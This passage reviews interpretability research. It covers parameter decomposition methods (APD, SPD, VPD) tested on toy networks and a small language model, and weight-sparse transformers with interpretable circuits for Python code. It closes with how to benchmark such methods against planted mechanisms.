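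On the compression networks, SPD recovered the columns with a similarity of 1.000 and nearly the right length. It also succeeded on a version with an extra layer that passes its input through unchanged, where APD failed. With five features in two dimensions, SPD correctly found five subcomponents for the compression and two for the extra layer. For deeper networks, the results still depended on the random seed.

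The two methods gave different results for the network that computes 100 functions. APD had split the matrix that writes the neurons' outputs into about 100 components, one per function. The newer method, SPD, found 50 subcomponents that are active together on every input, which amounts to a single large mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD's result is correct and that APD's was wrong because k was poorly chosen. They note that SPD's components match the original network more closely, and they say its results also fit theoretical predictions better. But they also write that they were originally unsure which result was correct. The correct decomposition of this matrix was therefore not known independently, and they relied partly on SPD's results to decide what it was.

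Knowing the mechanisms also helped with tuning. When the penalty on importance was too weak, several subcomponents responded to the same function. When it was too strong, SPD split the large mechanism into about 100 pieces. A researcher who expects 100 functions and one shared output step can tell which setting is right. In a language model, the weak, correct and strong penalties would give three different decompositions, and a researcher would need another way to choose among them.

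Other methods look for components in a network's weights without requiring them to add up to the original weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes one, local loss landscape decomposition, which reconstructs how the network's output would respond to small changes in its weights.

### Parameter decomposition in a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied another version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, whose mechanism is not known.

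The main change is in how VPD tests the subcomponents it considers unimportant. Setting them to random strengths can miss a problem when many small effects cancel. Suppose 500 subcomponents each raise a score by 0.01 and another 500 each lower it by 0.01. At random strengths, the total typically stays within about 0.1 of zero, but leaving on only the subcomponents that raise the score increases it by 5. VPD searches for such harmful combinations during training and adjusts the decomposition to withstand them.

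Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme example to show why leaving on any combination of unneeded components has to be harmless. One could invent a separate component for each training input that gives the right output on that input, then add one last component, never used, so that they all sum to the original weights. This split would be perfectly faithful and use one component per input, but it would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. It fails as soon as the components for other inputs are left on.

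VPD ended with about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 were active at each position in a text. The model's prediction loss was 2.72 with all subcomponents on, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the active ones on, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

Some of the subcomponents suggest that attention heads would have been the wrong candidates for this model. One pair, for example, made the model attend to recent tokens in several heads of the same layer at once. Both members of the pair were important on more than 96% of tokens.

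Two further checks provide evidence against treating the decomposition as the model's true list of mechanisms. The table shows how much an adversary could change the model's predictions using only subcomponents that VPD had marked as unimportant. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predictions are unchanged.

| Steps taken by the adversary | Change in predictions |
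|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness but argue that requiring complete robustness may be too strict, since an adversary can add up tiny effects that would never matter in practice, as in the example with 1,000 subcomponents. They don't know how much robustness to require.

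The other check repeated the decomposition with five random seeds. For a typical subcomponent, the most similar one from another seed had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 in both the direction it reads and the direction it writes. For the two directions together, the similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Transcoders, which imitate a layer using sparse latents, reached 0.81 when trained in the usual way on each layer's activations, but only 0.44 when trained on the model's final output, as VPD is. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that there may be a range of equally good decompositions rather than a single correct one.

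The number of subcomponents was more stable than their identity. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times the usual number, it used 6,500 to 7,000 each time, whereas transcoders used almost all the latents they were given. This is good evidence that VPD does not keep splitting its components the way SAEs split features.

### Training networks to be sparse

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took a different approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They started with a dense network and, after each training step, kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from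 and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

Sparse weights don't guarantee that each task uses a small circuit, so Gao and colleagues measured circuit size on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reached a set accuracy with every other node fixed at its average activation. A node here is as small as a single neuron or attention-head channel. At any given level of task performance, circuits in the sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

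The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in an early layer detects quotation marks, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues tested whether such circuits are sufficient and necessary. The circuits still did their tasks when every other node was fixed at its average, and the models did the tasks badly when only the circuit's nodes were removed. Passing both tests rules out a separate pathway that can do the task by itself, but not every alternative circuit. Suppose a behaviour needs component K and at least one of A and B. The circuits {K, A} and {K, B} are both sufficient, and removing either one stops the behaviour because it removes K. Each circuit therefore passes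 both tests without being the whole mechanism. The overlapping subgraphs that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 may be related in this way.

A better test is whether the explanation predicts something new. Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector over the text so far, much like the compiled program that counts "x", and checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore close long nested lists with only one bracket, and the full model, with nothing removed, does so. Gao and colleagues could also make it treat a flat list as nested by placing unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. The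 explanation is still simplified, since it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons in the circuit.

For a model of a given size, sparser weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

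### From sparse models to dense ones

A sparse model may solve a task differently from the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. Before each attention layer and each perceptron, one part of a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another part does the reverse. Training requires accurate translations. It also requires models that combine layers from both to match the dense model's output.

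They then picked a node in the sparse model by hand, changed its activation, and translated the change into the dense model. In the first test, they gave the model a string that opened with a double quotation mark and set the node that encodes the type of mark to its value for a single quotation mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second test, they changed a node that distinguishes lines that end in a colon, such as "while True", from lines that don't, such as "return True". The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

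These results show that the dense model contains information about the type of quotation mark in a form that affects its output, but not that it processes this information with the same connections as the sparse model. Averaging the difference in the dense model's own activations between the two kinds of string might have given a direction with the same effect, without any sparse model. Gao and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary, and it covers two nodes in small models.

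The bracket circuit provides some indirect evidence that dense models also average over the text. Dense models of similar ability made more mistakes on long nested lists too, as they would if they used an average. Other algorithms could also get worse with length, so confirming this would require finding the average inside the dense model.

The larger circuits in dense models are harder to interpret. A dense model could run the same algorithm as a sparse one with each variable spread over many neurons, or it could run a more complicated algorithm. Comparing the number of neurons in the circuits cannot distinguish these possibilities.

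### From planted mechanisms to unknown ones

If a method fails on a planted mechanism, researchers have good reason to distrust it on a harder network. A success is harder to interpret because its relevance depends on how closely the planted network resembles the unknown one. Recovering compiled programs shows that a search works when the candidate variables are right, the mechanism is sparse and nothing is redundant. Researchers need separate evidence that a new network meets these conditions before they rely on the search there.

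It also matters how often a method reports a sparse mechanism where there is none. Suppose a method returns a small, convincing circuit for 90% of networks with a sparse mechanism, but also for 60% of networks without one. If half of all networks have sparse mechanisms, then only 60% of the convincing circuits come from networks that have one, since 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. Tests on planted sparse mechanisms measure the 90% rate, but not how often the method returns a convincing circuit for networks without a sparse mechanism.

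Benchmarks should therefore include networks whose mechanisms are dense or redundant. The toy model with the unchanging extra layer is a small example of a dense mechanism, because almost every input uses the whole layer. APD did well on sparse mechanisms but failed this test. A redundant network with two sufficient pathways is just as easy to build, and would show whether a method reports both. Bayat Makou and colleagues did something similar when they trained networks with two different rules to confirm that their tests could tell them apart.

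The settings also have to work on networks they weren't tuned on. If a researcher tunes a penalty until it gives the known answer, success on that network is partly due to the tuning. A fairer test would choose the settings on one group of planted networks and apply them unchanged to another. Even that may not be enough for a language model, since the best number of active components probably depends on the network, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for SAE latents.

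A planted mechanism can also show which checks are worth using when the true mechanism is unknown. A researcher could plant several mechanisms, run a decomposition with different seeds, and see whether components that recur across seeds are correct more often than those that don't. If they are, recurrence is useful evidence in an ordinary network too. The same experiment could test whether explanations that predict new failures, as the bracket circuit did, are correct more often than those that only reproduce the network's outputs.
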